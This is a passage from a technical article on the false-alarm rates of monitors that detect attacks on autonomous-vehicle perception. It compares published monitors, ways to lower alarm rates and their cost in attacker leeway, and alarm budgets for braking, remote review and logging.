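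- If a box disappears but the points inside it are still where they should be, an attacker has hidden the object.
- If the class changes but the points are still where they should be, an attacker has caused a misclassification.

The rules handle occlusion better than a check that uses only boxes. When a pedestrian walks behind a van, the points on the pedestrian disappear too, so the error should rise and prevent an alarm. But flicker meets the first rule, because the object is still in view and only the detection is missing. Similarly, a natural class flip meets the second rule.

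Under the published rules, the monitor can raise an alarm for an inconsistency that lasts only one frame. It could therefore raise one for most of the 5,200 to 30,200 detection gaps per hour estimated earlier for ten objects in view, but nobody has measured its alarm rate on such gaps.

Xu and colleagues studied false positives in simulated sun, rain at night and fog, with ten simulations for each attack and setting, but they give no false-positive rate, so their results cannot be converted into alarms per hour. False alarms occurred on motorways, where higher speed left fewer stable points to follow. In fog, their monitor and two other defences, PercepGuard and DetectorGuard, all had a success rate of zero. Xu and colleagues attribute this to poor detection and poor point matching, which led to flickering boxes and false detections. This is direct evidence that natural flicker can make several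 monitors fail at once.

### Why AUROC gives no alarm rate

Some papers summarise a monitor's performance with AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked sample gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect monitor scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. AUROC alone can't be converted into alarms per hour, because the alarm rate depends on the chosen threshold and AUROC averages over all thresholds.

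Two monitors with an AUROC of 0.95 can therefore have very different false-alarm rates. Suppose the first monitor scores 5% of clean samples above every attacked sample and the rest below all of them. It cannot detect any attacked samples without also flagging that 5%, which at 36,000 checks an hour is 1,800 false alarms an hour. Suppose the second monitor scores 5% of attacked samples below every clean sample and the rest above all of them. A suitable threshold would then catch 95% of attacked samples with no false alarms.

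*Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2026) presents AION, a monitor that illustrates how much an AUROC can leave out. AION detects attacks that change the time stamps on sensor data so that the vehicle combines a camera image with a LiDAR frame from a different moment. A neural network learns to produce similar descriptions of images and LiDAR frames from the same moment. AION compares the latest descriptions over a short window and finds their best alignment in time. The anomaly score rises if that alignment pairs frames from different moments or if the match is poor.

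AION's main results are AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.98 for attacks on a single sensor, which can't be converted into alarms per hour. However, the appendix describes a threshold set at the 99th percentile of scores on clean data, so by design about 1% of clean windows exceed it. AION checks a new window each time a pair of frames arrives, and Shahriar and colleagues ran their hardware test at about 10 pairs a second. At that rate, AION would make about 36,000 checks an hour and raise up to about 360 false alarms.

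At that threshold, which already allows a false alarm every ten seconds, AION misses most attacked windows despite an average AUROC of about 0.95. On nuScenes, when the attack affected only the camera, it detected 25% to 49% of attacked windows across seven attack patterns, with an average of 36%. On KITTI, the figure was as low as 3% for one pattern. An attack usually spans many windows, so the chance of detecting it at least once is higher than the per-window rate.

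The 1% is also a target, and clean driving on other hardware could exceed it. AION's score depends on how well the sensors are synchronised. In the hardware test, the score stayed low without an attack, but Shahriar and colleagues note that keeping it near zero would require proper calibration. AION compares the sensors' data directly, so flickering boxes do not affect it. Its natural false alarms would come from timing faults, such as dropped frames, network delays and clocks that drift apart. Several of the attack patterns imitate these faults, and the monitor could not distinguish the real faults from the imitations.

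*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) also does not use boxes. It takes images from three overlapping cameras at two successive moments and classifies them as clean or as one of three known attacks, which blur the images, add coloured stripes or insert ghost objects. It checks whether the three views agree and whether each camera's second image follows plausibly from its first.

Sahu and colleagues ran their driving simulations at 20 steps a second, or 72,000 checks an hour. Each 0.1 percentage point of false positives would add 72 flagged frames an hour. To average one flagged frame an hour, the rate would have to be 0.0014%. Distinguishing that rate from zero would require testing a very large number of clean frames. Simulated images may also lack the glare, dirt and water drops that could make real camera views disagree.

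### Comparing monitors that count different things

PercepGuard's 370 false alarms an hour and 3D-TC2's 1,490 or fewer are not directly comparable, because the first figure counts tracks and the second counts frames. BDD100K has about ten labelled objects in each frame. If 5% of them belong to falsely flagged tracks, and each track stays flagged while it is in view, then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of frames contain at least one PercepGuard alarm. 3D-TC2 flags 20.7% of frames, about half as many, even though its hourly figure is up to four times as high.

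AION and PercepGuard present the opposite problem, with nearly the same hourly count (360 and 370) but alarms of different lengths. AION's windows arrive a tenth of a second apart, so the 360 flagged ones add up to 36 seconds an hour. A falsely flagged track in BDD100K could keep PercepGuard in alarm for about four seconds, since the average object is in view for five. A driver would probably find AION much less intrusive, especially if its flagged windows clustered into a few incidents.

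Traffic also affects the units differently. If the number of objects doubles, a monitor that checks each track makes twice as many checks, so its alarms double at a constant error rate. A monitor that gives one answer per frame makes the same number of checks, but each frame has twice as many chances for an error. If it flags 20.7% of frames and errors on different objects are independent, doubling the objects raises the share to 1 − 0.793², or 37%. The share slightly less than doubles because a frame with two errors still counts once.

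A paper could avoid these problems by reporting the hours of clean driving, the number of separate alarms, the total time in alarm and the average number of objects in view. None of the clean-data results above includes all four, so the final table keeps the original units. It assumes BDD100K's rate of 7,300 objects an hour for monitors that check tracks or object sequences.

| Monitor | Unit of check | Reported false-positive rate | Checks per hour | Implied alarms per hour | Main caveat |
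|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | Track | 5% | 7,300 | 370 | Excludes false tracks and identity switches |
| PercepGuard, retest by Yu and colleagues | Object sequence | 23.3% | 7,300 | 1,700 | Rate and traffic density come from different data |
| CARLO | LiDAR frame | 47.2–47.9% | 7,200 | 3,400–3,450 | Flags clean and attacked frames about equally often |
| 3D-TC2 | LiDAR frame | 16.3–20.7% | 7,200 | 1,170–1,490 | Counts flagged frames, not separate incidents |
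| ADoPT | LiDAR frame | 4.5–9.3% | 7,200 | 320–670 | Settings chosen using the same results |
| PhySense, nuScenes | Object sequence | 4.8–5.1% | 7,300 | 350–380 | Excludes objects the detector naturally misclassifies |
| PhySense, KITTI | Object sequence | 0% | 7,300 | 0 | Same exclusion; KITTI also supplied training examples |
| AION | Short window of camera and LiDAR pairs | Under 1% (target) | 36,000 | Up to 360 | Misses most attacked windows at this setting |
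| AD² | Set of three camera views | No rate used here | 72,000 | 72 for each 0.1 percentage point | Simulated driving only |
| Visual odometry monitor by Xu and colleagues | Object in each frame | None | Depends on traffic | No conversion possible | Natural flicker satisfies its alarm rule |

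## Lowering the alarm rate and what each method costs

A monitor that raises hundreds of false alarms an hour is unusable if each alarm makes the vehicle brake. An engineer can reduce false alarms by checking fewer objects, making the detector steadier, adjusting the thresholds, or requiring more evidence before an alarm. Most of these changes also let an attacker do more without triggering an alarm.

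### Checking only the objects that matter

The easiest way to lower the alarm rate is to skip objects that are far away, barely visible or unable to reach the vehicle's path. The example below starts from the average nuScenes frame, with 27 labelled vehicles and pedestrians, at 10 frames a second. Each row adds a filter to those above it. The number of objects left after each filter and the 1% false-positive rate are assumptions.

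| Objects checked | Objects per frame | Checks per hour | False alarms per hour | Attacks that go unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | 972,000 | 9,720 | None |
| Within 50 metres | 16 | 576,000 | 5,760 | Hiding a stopped car farther ahead |
| At least 40 pixels tall and 40% visible | 10 | 360,000 | 3,600 | Hiding a pedestrian who is mostly behind a parked car |
| Able to reach the planned path within 4 seconds | 3 | 108,000 | 1,080 | Hiding a car in a lane the vehicle may need later |

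The filters remove 89% of the checks. Alarms could fall by even more, because close, visible objects flicker less. But a fixed distance limit is dangerous at high speed, because at 130 km/h a car covers 50 metres in 1.4 seconds and needs just over 80 metres to stop, even with hard braking.

*Safe Perception* (2022) uses a simpler rule, which requires a safety monitor to cover at least the closest object in every lane within a safety zone around the vehicle. On a road with three lanes ahead, this would also leave three checks per frame, but it would not require a check on a pedestrian about to step off the pavement, who is not in any lane.

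Researchers disagree about which objects count as relevant. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) counts any object that affects how the vehicle drives, while some earlier work counts only those whose missed detection could lead to a collision. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (Mori, Storms and Peters, 2023) sets a stricter test, under which an object is irrelevant only if it cannot limit the vehicle's safe actions, even if it moves in the worst possible way while the vehicle is still reacting. *SURE-Val* (Storms, Mori and Peters, 2023) extends this test from motorways to cities and checks it by deleting the supposedly irrelevant objects from the input of a traffic prediction program. If the predictions get worse, the deleted objects included something important. A team can run the same experiment with its own planner.

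A strict filter could remove nearly all missed detections from consideration. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, ran a LiDAR detector that finds about 90% of objects on 1.4 hours of recorded driving. Only three misses could have caused a crash with severe injuries, although they assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still and that the car was driving at the speed limit. That is about two an hour, but with only three events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 6. The three misses lasted 17 frames in total, or about a second each, so a three-frame persistence rule would not have filtered out all of them. (The paper gives the rate as 12.1 faulty frames per second, but 17 frames in 1.4 hours is 12.1 per hour.)

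A filter this strict would also exclude an attack that could cause only a minor collision. Every relevance filter depends on distances and speeds from the perception software that the monitor is supposed to check. If a fault or an attack makes a car seem farther away than it is, the filter may exclude that car.

### Judging the risk to the planned path

A more selective monitor can first look for a fault and then ask whether it endangers the vehicle's plan. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, do this in four steps:

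1. A separate program identifies a likely fault. For example, the radar detects an obstacle but the camera does not.
2. The monitor builds an alternative scene that includes the obstacle.
3. It predicts many possible movements of the surrounding traffic in both scenes and gives each outcome a risk score, based for example on the distance and relative speed of the other vehicles.
4. It raises an alarm if the alternative scene is probably much riskier than the one the vehicle perceives.

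The last step estimates this probability:

R = P(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

Here A is the risk in the perceived scene and B is the risk in the alternative scene. The limit θ is set so that 99% of the outcomes in the perceived scene fall below it, so it rises when traffic is already risky. As a result, a small error about a distant cyclist does not cause an alarm just because another car is cutting in.

The monitor was tested on 100 simulated scenarios with faults, including a pedestrian whose detection flickered, and 24 of the scenarios led to a collision. The false alarm figures for the two comparison methods below are calculated from their published accuracy and detection rates.

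| Monitor | False alarms in 76 harmless scenarios | Collisions missed out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk (Antonante and colleagues) | 5 | 2 |
| Collision probability | 57 | 2 |
| Worst-case movement | 71 | 1 |

If the same 5 in 76 applied to PercepGuard's 370 false alarms an hour, about 24 would remain. This is a rough illustration, because the scenarios were designed by hand rather than sampled from natural faults. The alternative scenes were also made by adding a little noise to the objects' true positions, so the test did not cover failures in the first two steps. The risk estimate took 0.29 seconds on average, or about three frames at 10 frames a second.

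*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to predictions of where other road users will go, and flags only the errors that would harm the vehicle's plan.

### Making the detector steadier

Filters leave the detector's faults in place. Training can reduce the faults themselves, so the monitor does not have to ignore as much. Wang and colleagues, who developed the Stability Index, also propose a training method called prediction consistency learning. During training, the detector processes two versions of a scene, each randomly flipped, rotated and scaled. The versions can come from the same frame or from two frames a short time apart. The method reverses these changes, pairs the predictions for each object and adds a penalty when their errors differ:

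L = average over objects of [(c − c′)² + |p − p′| + |s − s′| + |h − h′|]

The four terms cover errors in confidence (c), position (p), size (s) and heading (h), and the prime marks the second version. Position errors are measured relative to the true object, so the object's real motion does not add to the penalty. If a box is 20 centimetres too far forward in both versions, the position term is zero, although the detector's ordinary training loss still penalises the error. If it is 20 centimetres too far forward in one version and 10 centimetres too far back in the other, the position term is 0.3. Confidence scores of 0.9 and 0.7 for the same car add 0.04.

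Another option is to give the detector several LiDAR frames at once. The table compares both methods for CenterPoint on the Waymo data. Accuracy is the mAPH score used earlier.

| Version of CenterPoint | Vehicle stability | Vehicle accuracy | Pedestrian stability | Pedestrian accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.5 | 73.7 | 68.4 | 69.5 |
| Four-frame input | 81.7 | 75.9 | 71.7 | 75.4 |
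| Consistency training, same frame | 85.4 | 75.6 | 71.9 | 70.2 |
| Consistency training, up to 16 frames apart | 86.0 | 74.5 | 73.1 | 67.8 |

Training on frames up to 16 apart gives the highest stability but lowers pedestrian accuracy by 1.7 points. Using two versions of the same frame is better for most purposes because it keeps about 90% of the gain in vehicle stability and slightly improves pedestrian accuracy. For pedestrians, four-frame input gives almost the same stability and much higher accuracy, but it needs more computing while the vehicle drives, whereas consistency training adds none after training.

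The gains depend on the detector. On DSVT, which was already more stable, consistency training added only 0.9 points for vehicles and 1.4 for pedestrians. It added less than a point for cyclists on either detector.

These figures cannot be converted into a reduction in alarms per hour, because the Stability Index does not separate missed detections from jitter. Flicker may decrease, since the confidence term alone raised vehicle stability from 80.9 to 84.0, and steadier scores should cross the threshold less often. To measure the change in alarms, a team would still have to run the old and new detectors on the same clean recordings and count the alarms.

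For cameras, Hou and colleagues similarly report that their video model's output varies 10% to 30% less over time than that of leading single-frame detectors. In *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) present an add-on for networks that predict which parts of the surrounding space are occupied. They report that it reduces flicker with very little extra computing, but warn that other methods of using past frames can be slow and can introduce noise that interferes with detection.

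A LiDAR monitor can also avoid the detector's errors by checking laser points instead of boxes. ADoPT does this and flagged far fewer clean frames than 3D-TC2, but it is slow, taking 2.1 seconds per frame. Cho and colleagues cut this to 0.7 seconds by merging neighbouring points, but the faster version kept only about 87% of the original detection accuracy.

### Thresholds that depend on conditions

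A detector can reduce flicker around the confidence threshold by using a high threshold for new objects and a lower one for objects it is already reporting. The parked car from the earlier example flickered eight times in ten frames at a threshold of 0.7. It would flicker twice if the detector needed 0.7 to report a new car but only 0.5 to keep reporting it. The drawback is that once a false object reaches 0.7, the detector keeps reporting it until its score falls below 0.5.

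Another option is to lower the threshold for objects that would be dangerous to miss. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Object criticality for safer navigation*, tested this on ten nuScenes scenes. They rated each detected object by its distance, whether it was on a collision course and how soon it could collide. They then measured how far the planned path differed from a path based on the true objects, with 0 meaning no difference.

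Removing the low-rated objects reduced the median difference from 22.7 to 9.0 with one detector but barely changed the average with another. Keeping every top-rated object, however low its confidence, increased the median to 27.3 because many of these objects did not exist. In one scene, though, this restored a real bus that the normal threshold had removed. Ceccarelli and Montecchi suggest making the confidence threshold depend on the rating but have not tested this.

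The time a monitor waits before raising an alarm can also depend on distance. If a stationary object disappears from the vehicle's path, the longest safe wait is:

wait = (distance − braking distance) / speed − reaction time

At 50 km/h, with braking at 6 metres per second squared and a reaction time of half a second, the monitor can wait 2.7 seconds for an object 60 metres away, 1.2 seconds at 40 metres and only 0.1 seconds at 25 metres. But close objects are also the most stable. Using a detector with 16-frame input, Wang and colleagues measured a Stability Index of 95.5 within 30 metres, 90.6 from 30 to 50 metres and 83.2 beyond that. A short wait may therefore add fewer alarms for close objects than for distant ones.

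When an object suddenly appears, the time limit depends more on the car behind. Oboril and colleagues calculate that on German motorways, a false object would have to cause hard braking for more than a second before a severe rear-end crash became likely. A monitor there therefore has about a second to identify the object as false.

In the earlier example of dense traffic, where a 15-frame persistence rule failed, the rule would need 49 frames, or 4.9 seconds, to meet a target of one alarm an hour. Using the longer wait only in dense traffic keeps the monitor fast elsewhere, but 4.9 seconds is too long for an object 60 metres ahead at 50 km/h, so the monitor needs more evidence about each disappearance.

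### Checking whether something blocks the view

Occlusion is the most useful explanation to test, because it is common and leaves evidence in the scene. When an object disappears, the monitor can extrapolate its position and check whether a nearer object blocks the view of that position. If so, the monitor delays the alarm until the hidden object should have reappeared.

In the earlier example of the pedestrian and the van, this test would prevent both alarms. In frame 14, the van's box covers the pedestrian's predicted position, so the persistence check raises no alarm. In frame 17, the pedestrian appears at the edge of the van, where a person without a history is unsurprising. Objects often pass out of sight and return in city traffic, so the test could prevent many alarms there. It does not prevent alarms caused by flicker when the object is in full view.

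Using bounding boxes to check for occlusion can cause both false alarms and missed ones. A hedge or wall usually has no box, so the monitor would still raise an alarm for a pedestrian who walks behind one. A box can also cover visible space, such as the gap under a lorry, so the monitor could ignore a real detection failure there. LiDAR can help by showing where the laser beams stop, but this evidence is unreliable if the boxes fit badly. CARLO, which relies on this evidence, flagged almost half of all clean frames.

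Any attack near a large vehicle now has an innocent explanation. The monitor cannot distinguish a pedestrian who has stopped behind the van from one who has come out but is hidden by an attack. The vehicle can reduce the danger by continuing to account for the person while it delays the alarm. Antonante and colleagues describe planning methods that add possible hidden road users to the scene, so the car would slow down for the pedestrian in either case.

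### Confirmation by a second sensor

A monitor can wait for a second sensor to lose the object before it raises an alarm. If a camera and a LiDAR each miss an object in 5% of frames, and their misses are independent, both miss it in only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of frames. When rain or a parked lorry affects both sensors, they tend to fail together, so the rate is higher.

Without knowing how the misses are related, we can say only that the probability p of both sensors missing the object lies in this range:

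max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ p ≤ min(a, b)

Here a and b are the two miss rates. Antonante and colleagues use this standard result in their risk estimate. If two sensors each miss the object in 5% of frames, both could miss it together in anywhere from 0% to 5% of frames.

The table shows how much the cause matters in hypothetical examples, using the earlier figure of 360,000 object-frames an hour. In the rain example, it rains 10% of the time, and each sensor misses 32% of objects in rain and 2% when dry. In the occlusion example, 3% of object-frames are hidden from both sensors, and the other misses are independent.

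| Relation between misses | Each sensor misses | Both miss | Object-frames missed by both per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 0.25% | 900 |
| Shared rain | 5% | 1.06% | 3,820 |
| Shared occlusion | 5% | 3.04% | 10,950 |
| Always together | 5% | 5% | 18,000 |

In the occlusion example, the second sensor removes only 39% of the missed object-frames, although multiplying the sensors' miss rates would predict 95%. A team should therefore measure how often both sensors fail at the same time, separately for rain, darkness and occlusion. Sensors in different positions, or a camera on another vehicle, would help more with occlusion than a second sensor beside the first.

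Requiring both sensors to lose an object before raising an alarm also means that an attack on only one of them goes undetected. This is acceptable if the vehicle keeps the object that the other sensor still detects. But Antonante and colleagues point out that a system that gives more weight to its camera than its radar may discard a correct radar detection as false. The vehicle would then lose the object without an alarm.

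The opposite rule, raising an alarm whenever the sensors disagree, catches attacks on a single sensor but increases false alarms. If each sensor independently missed 5% of objects in each frame, the two would disagree in 9.5% of object-frames, almost twice the miss rate of one sensor alone. A compromise is to use disagreement to start a closer check, such as the risk estimate described earlier, and brake only for faults that threaten the planned path.

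### What tolerance gives an attacker

A monitor that tolerates natural faults will also tolerate attacks that resemble them. If it ignores gaps of up to a second, for example, it will miss an attack that hides an object for less than a second. In simulation, Jha and colleagues showed that manipulation can stay within a detector's normal range of error and still endanger the vehicle. Better statistics cannot fully solve this problem for a monitor that receives only bounding boxes.

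The tolerated attacks may be too short or too distant to change how the vehicle drives. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, using published attacks that hide stop signs from object detectors. They filmed printed versions of the signs to measure how often four detectors missed them at each distance, then applied those rates in a driving simulator with a tracker, planner and controls. The most effective attack hid the sign in 71% of frames on average, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

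The attacks mostly worked from far away. In one case, the car needed about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph, and the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, so the tracker was following the sign in time for the car to brake. For an attack like this, an alarm at long range would have added little safety.

The result does not justify tolerating every short or distant fault. The simulation dropped detections at random in each frame, but real misses span consecutive frames, which makes a tracker more likely to lose an object. With other tracker and braking settings, one of the same attacks made the car run the stop sign in an average of 18% of tests. Redesigning attacks to account for the whole vehicle raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points. When the target was a pedestrian instead of a stop sign, an existing attack caused collisions in about 47% of runs.

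How long a monitor can safely wait before raising an alarm depends on the object, the speed, the tracker and the brakes. A team can measure the limit in simulation by removing an object from the perception output for longer and longer periods, at different distances, until the vehicle no longer stops in time. The monitor's wait has to be shorter than this limit and leave enough time to respond. If clean driving still produces too many alarms at that setting, the team can't safely lengthen the wait, so it has to reduce the faults or find evidence that separates them from attacks.

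## Deciding what alarm rate is acceptable and how much driving proves it

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what the vehicle does in response. A false alarm that only saves a recording uses some storage, while one that triggers emergency braking can cause a rear-end crash. US investigations of "phantom braking", in which a car brakes for no visible reason, illustrate the second case. They concern driver-assistance systems rather than attack monitors, but the driver behind faces the same sudden slowing.

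### What unneeded braking has done on the road

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) spent four years investigating Teslas that slowed suddenly under cruise control or Autopilot. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead in the lane. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 metres per second squared, a little over half the rate of 6 assumed earlier for hard braking.

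NHTSA has also investigated Hondas whose automatic emergency braking activated for no apparent reason. Carrier Management (2024) gives the figures for the CR-V and Accord, and NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* gives those for the Insight and Passport.

| Cars | Response | Number of cars | Reports | Reports per 1,000 cars | Crashes | Crashes per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
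| Tesla Model 3 and Y | Slowing | 695,000 | 25,900 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | Emergency braking | About 3 million | 2,876 | 1 | 47 | 16 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | Emergency braking | 295,125 | 475 | 1.6 | 3 | 6 |

Tesla had far more reports per car, yet NHTSA closed its Tesla investigation without action, citing a low demonstrated hazard. It moved both Honda investigations to an engineering analysis, the stage it must complete before it can demand a recall. Harm per event seems to have mattered more than the number of events, although Tesla reports had also fallen to 19 in 2025. NHTSA adds that closing the case is not a finding that the cars have no defect.

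These counts cannot be converted into an hourly rate of unneeded braking. When the Tesla investigation opened, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) listed 354 complaints about an estimated 416,000 cars. Automotive Fleet says the complaints arrived over nine months. If each car drove for an hour a day, that is about one complaint per 320,000 hours. But many drivers never complain, and Automotive Fleet says the braking often happened repeatedly in a single drive, so the real rate of unneeded braking must have been many times higher.

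The crash shares are uncertain too. Drivers who crash are more likely to file a report, which makes emergency braking look more dangerous than it is. Of the 1,294 complaints that NHTSA received directly about the CR-V and Accord, 31 alleged a crash, or 24 per 1,000. On the other hand, these drivers could override the car, and a driverless vehicle has nobody at the wheel to do that.

### The base-rate problem

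If attacks are rare, nearly every alarm can be false, even with a good monitor. Axelsson explained this problem for computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), using the example of a small office whose computers log a million records a day. Two break-ins a day leave traces in ten records each, so 20 of the million records come from attacks. If a detector catches all 20 and has a false-positive rate of 0.001%, it also flags 10 innocent records, and a third of its alarms are false. At a rate of 0.1%, it flags 1,000 innocent records, and 98% of its alarms are false.

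The results below assume one attack per 100,000 hours of driving. This rate is only illustrative, and the results change in proportion to it. Over that time, a monitor that detects 99% of attacks and raises one false alarm an hour would produce, on average, 0.99 real alarms and 100,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 100,000 would be real.

| Average time between false alarms | False alarms for each real one | Share of alarms that are real |
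|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 101,000 | 0.001% |
| 100 hours | 1,010 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 hours | 101 | 1% |
| 100,000 hours | 1 | 50% |

Better detection cannot fix a low share of real alarms. Raising the detection rate from 50% to 99% only doubles that share, and almost no further gain is possible. Reducing false alarms can help much more, because their rate can fall by a factor of thousands.

Axelsson doubts that people would keep responding if even half of the alarms were false. He bases this on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run such experiments on computer security. By that standard, a person handling attack alarms from vehicles could tolerate about one false alarm per 100,000 hours.

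He also recalls the old advice that an intruder should strike during working hours, when staff are used to false burglar alarms. The equivalent for vehicles would be to attack in dense traffic or heavy rain, when natural faults set off the monitor most often.

### A budget for each response

Trust matters less when the vehicle responds automatically. A team can then compare the crashes that the response prevents with those it causes. The two are equal when:

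false alarms per hour = attacks per hour × detection rate / chance that a false response causes a crash

For emergency braking, the CR-V and Accord figures suggest a crash chance of 47/2,876, or 1.6%. With the assumed attack rate, the budget is 0.0000099/0.016, which is about 0.0006 false alarms an hour, or one per 1,650 hours.

The other Honda figures would put the acceptable rate between one false alarm per 640 hours and one per 2,400 hours. If drivers reported every crash but only a tenth of the other false activations, the true chance of a crash per false activation would be about a tenth as high, and one false alarm per 165 hours would be acceptable. The attack rate is the least certain of these inputs. If attacks happened once per million hours instead of once per 100,000, the acceptable rate would fall to one false alarm per 16,500 hours.

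The formula also overstates the monitor's benefit, because it assumes that every attack would otherwise cause a crash and that braking always prevents it. A team that wants the monitor to prevent ten crashes for each one it causes needs a budget ten times stricter.

None of the 25,900 Tesla reports of slowing down involved a crash, so the chance of a crash per reported event is probably below 3/25,900, or 0.012% (explained later in this section). With that bound, the same formula allows one false alarm per 12 hours. Passengers may well demand fewer, since thousands of owners complained about slowdowns that hurt nobody.

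A remote operator's time sets a different limit. Suppose one operator covers 20 vehicles, spends a minute on each alarm and can spend a quarter of each hour on false ones. That allows 15 false alarms an hour across the 20 vehicles, or 0.75 per vehicle. At PercepGuard's estimated 370 false alarms an hour, each vehicle would need about six operators working full time on false alarms.

But even 0.75 an hour is too many if the operator's job is to recognise attacks. The operator would handle 120 false alarms in an eight-hour shift. A real attack would occur about once in 625 shifts, after about 75,000 false alarms. An operator is also too slow to help with an obstacle directly ahead, since a car at 50 km/h travels more than 800 metres in a minute. Remote review suits a vehicle that has already slowed or stopped.

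Logging can tolerate a higher alarm rate than the other responses, but it also has a limit. If each alarm saves 20 seconds of sensor data, 18 alarms an hour would save the data from 10% of all driving. At 180 an hour, the vehicle would be recording continuously.

| Response | What sets the limit | Most false alarms per vehicle per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Save 20 seconds of data | Recordings cover at most 10% of driving (assumed) | 18 |
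| Ask a remote operator | Workload (assumed) | 0.75 |
| Slow down | Crashes caused equal crashes prevented | 0.09, or one per 12 hours |
| Emergency braking | Crashes caused equal crashes prevented | 0.0006, or one per 1,650 hours |

The strictest budget allows an alarm rate about 30,000 times lower than the loosest. A single monitor can meet several of these budgets if it uses a different threshold for each action, so that it saves a recording on weak evidence but brakes only on strong evidence.

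### Weighing false alarms against undetected attacks

A monitor can achieve a long time between false alarms by hardly ever firing. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues proposed judging monitors by both the average time between false alarms and the most damage per unit of time that an attacker can do without causing an alarm.

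Urbina and colleagues judge a monitor by how much harm an attacker can do without being detected, rather than by its detection rate. They assume the attacker knows the monitor, including its threshold, and always stays just below that threshold. The detection rate against this attacker is zero at every threshold, so it can't be used to compare monitors. But the attacker still has to imitate normal behaviour to stay undetected, and a good monitor leaves little room for harm.

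They prefer time between false alarms to a false-positive rate for two reasons. Operators can easily grasp "one false alarm an hour", whereas a rate of 0.1% sounds low even when nearly every alarm is false. A rate is also hard to convert into alarms per hour if the monitor sometimes waits for more data before it decides. Giraldo repeats the second argument in *A New Metric to Compare Anomaly Detection Algorithms In Cyber-Physical Systems*.

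They tried the method on a small water-treatment plant, where the attacker falsified a water-level sensor to make a tank overflow. They compared a monitor that tested each reading separately with one that used CUSUM, the cumulative sum described earlier. When both had the same time between false alarms, CUSUM restricted the attacker much more. It prevented a spill with about 170 minutes between false alarms, while the reading-by-reading test prevented one only at thresholds that caused many false alarms.

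A test of single readings needs a threshold above the largest normal errors, so an attacker can add nearly that much at every step. With CUSUM, once the cumulative sum is close to its threshold, the attacker can add only the allowance b at each step, which has to exceed just the average error. Suppose a monitor checks a car's position 10 times a second against a prediction based on its last reported position. With a limit of 50 centimetres per frame, an attacker could make the car appear to drift by 5 metres a second. With CUSUM and an allowance of 10 centimetres, the drift would be about 1 metre a second.

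The same comparison works for persistence rules. The table below uses the earlier formula and assumes 10,000 natural faults an hour, 10 frames a second and a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h. The chance that a natural fault lasts another frame is q.

| Required time between false alarms | Longest undetected gap, q = 0.5 | Longest undetected gap, q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4 s (19 m) | 4.2 s (58 m) |
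| 1,000 hours | 2.4 s (33 m) | 7.3 s (101 m) |

A detector whose faults end quickly is safer at any false-alarm target. Going from one false alarm an hour to one per 1,000 hours adds one second to the wait before an alarm with such a detector, and three seconds with one whose faults last longer. A fair test of how much damage an attack can do undetected must also include attacks that let the object reappear for a frame to reset the count of missed frames.

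Applying this method to driving raises two problems. A water tank follows a simple equation, so Urbina and colleagues could calculate a strong undetected attack. Nobody can do the same for a neural network that processes camera images, so a team knows only the worst attack it managed to find in testing. The time between false alarms is also hard to measure. Their water-level experiment included eight hours without attacks, so an average of 170 minutes between false alarms means there were only about three. With so few, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 55 minutes to 13 hours.

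Anand, Hassan and Sandberg (2025), in *Feasibility of Randomized Detector Tuning for Attack Impact Mitigation*, study a monitor whose operator switches at random between a strict threshold and a loose one. For example, the strict setting might give 10 hours between false alarms and allow 2 units of damage, while the loose one gives 30 hours and allows 4. By their calculation, using each setting half the time averages 20 hours and 3 units, which is better than a fixed setting that gives 20 hours and allows 3.5. Switching helps when damage rises quickly at first and then levels off as the time between false alarms grows. If damage instead rises slowly at first and then faster, which can happen with a single sensor, switching allows more damage than a fixed setting.

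Their calculation averages the times between false alarms, but if the threshold changes at every step, the overall alarm rate is the average of the individual rates. In the example, rates of one per 10 hours and one per 30 hours average to one per 15 hours rather than one per 20. A fixed threshold with 15 hours between false alarms might allow no more damage than switching does. The proofs also assume a linear system with normally distributed noise, so the idea needs testing on driving data before anyone relies on it.

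### What counts as a false alarm

So far, every alarm without an attack has counted as false. That definition is right for a security team that investigates attackers, but an alarm about a natural failure can still prevent a crash. Before the Tempe crash, an alarm about the changing classifications of the pedestrian would have been false by that definition, but it could have started braking seconds earlier.

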